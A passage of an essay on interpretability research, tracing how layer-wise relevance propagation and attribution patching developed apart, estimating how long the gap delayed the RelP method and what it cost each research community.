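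Convenience and the difference in purpose were probably the main reasons mechanistic interpretability researchers were slow to adopt LRP, with distrust a lesser one. Publication on blogs is more relevant to why LRP's developers took so long to adopt patching.

### How long was the delay?

The dates put limits on how much earlier RelP could have appeared:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Bach and colleagues publish LRP |
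| 2017 | Ancona and colleagues show that LRP is gradient × input with different slopes at the nonlinear functions |
| December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues describe freezing attention |
| February 2022 | Ali and colleagues publish LRP rules for attention and normalization; Nanda begins work on attribution patching |
| 2023 | Nanda publishes attribution patching; Syed and colleagues extend it to connections |
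| 2024 | New LRP papers cover activation functions and gates; AtP\* and integrated-gradients steps appear |
| August 2025 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues publish RelP |

The longest defensible estimate of the delay is about two and a half years, counting from 2023, when Nanda published attribution patching. Counting from the transformer rules of February 2022 would add a year in which nobody outside Anthropic could have improved the method. Nanda did the work in February and March 2022 but took about a year to publish it because he finished it in his spare time.

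LRP's 2022 rules would have added little to attribution patching in 2023. Ali and colleagues froze attention and normalization but kept the ordinary gradient for the activation functions. Nanda's post also suggests freezing attention and normalization, in the case of attention because each head then becomes linear, so attribution patching should work well on it. Someone who applied Ali and colleagues' rules to attribution patching would have arrived at two suggestions already in the post.

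RelP's largest gains were on MLP outputs, where the important change is the identity rule for activation functions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite *MambaLRP* for that rule. Two of them, Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle, wrote that 2024 paper with Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller.

The algebra behind the rule had been available since Ancona and colleagues' work in 2017, and the change takes only a few lines of code. But even Ali and colleagues, in the Berlin group, had not used it for transformers in 2022. The delay is only 12 to 18 months if counted from 2024, when published rules covered the whole of a modern language model.

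The timing of the second version of RelP also supports the shorter estimate. Arora and colleagues say they developed the method concurrently with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. Two groups arrived at the same combination soon after the rules matured, which suggests that the missing rules delayed it more than the missing citations did.

### What the delay may have cost

The easiest effect of the gap to identify is duplicated work. Both traditions worked out how to freeze attention and normalization, and AtP\* fixed a failure in flat regions that Shrikumar and colleagues had demonstrated in 2016. Each fix is short, so the duplication probably wasted little effort.

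Unused results may have mattered more. When Kramár and colleagues left others to test whether freezing normalization helps, Ali and colleagues had already proved that gradient × input loses almost all of its total attribution at a normalization layer. The proof concerns conservation, so it would not have settled how well frozen gradients predict patching, but it would have been a good reason to run the test.

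At worst, weak attribution scores may have led researchers to wrong conclusions. The most likely example is the belief that circuits made of neurons are too large to be useful, which encouraged people to train sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Arora and colleagues later undermined that belief, but most of their improvement came from measuring the neurons at a different point in the MLP, a change unrelated to LRP, and RelP closed only the remaining gap.

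Better scores alone would therefore not have overturned the belief in 2023. Researchers also trained new units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Still, Arora and colleagues point out that learned features leave uninterpretable error terms and need extra compute to follow a model through training. If RelP had appeared earlier, it might have persuaded some groups to try neurons first.

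The gap in citations seems to have done little harm overall. Nanda recommended checking the highest scores with exact patching, and he invited others to look for important components that attribution patching missed. Anyone who followed this advice had some protection against overestimates, though less against missed components.

The early circuits also consisted mainly of attention heads, for which attribution patching was already accurate in GPT-2 small. LRP could help more once researchers turned to individual neurons in larger models, and by then its rules were nearly ready. The gap plausibly led to about a year of less accurate neuron scores and some repeated derivations, but no major finding clearly depended on it.

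### What LRP's developers missed

The Berlin group may have lost more time than the circuit researchers. Vig and colleagues published activation patching for language models in 2020, five years before RelP. Patching measures the effect of changing a unit, so the group could have used it to choose among LRP's rules by comparing the units' scores with those effects. This would have been useful in 2022, when Sixt and Landgraf argued that deep Taylor decomposition could justify any explanation. Part of the dispute that followed was about whether heatmaps visibly changed, and patching could have provided measured effects inside the network instead.

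Berlin researchers had experimental tests, such as pixel-flipping, but mostly used them to evaluate input attributions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write that earlier studies had examined the difficulties self-attention poses for input attribution, but that systematic studies of internal layers "remain limited". Closer contact with circuit research would have given the Berlin researchers a reason to study internal layers systematically and matched prompts to use in those studies.

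LRP may also have missed out on researchers and funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of the growth in interpretability research to mechanistic interpretability. They describe millions in grants from charities concerned about AI risk and strong interest from students who had not yet started a doctorate. Some of those students might have worked on propagation rules if their reading lists had covered the topic.

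MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, eventually helped connect the two groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key point of entry into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Rezaei Jafari, who came from the older attribution tradition and had already published LRP rules in Berlin, completed the foundational experiments for RelP during the programme and with its support. Nanda co-authored the resulting paper.
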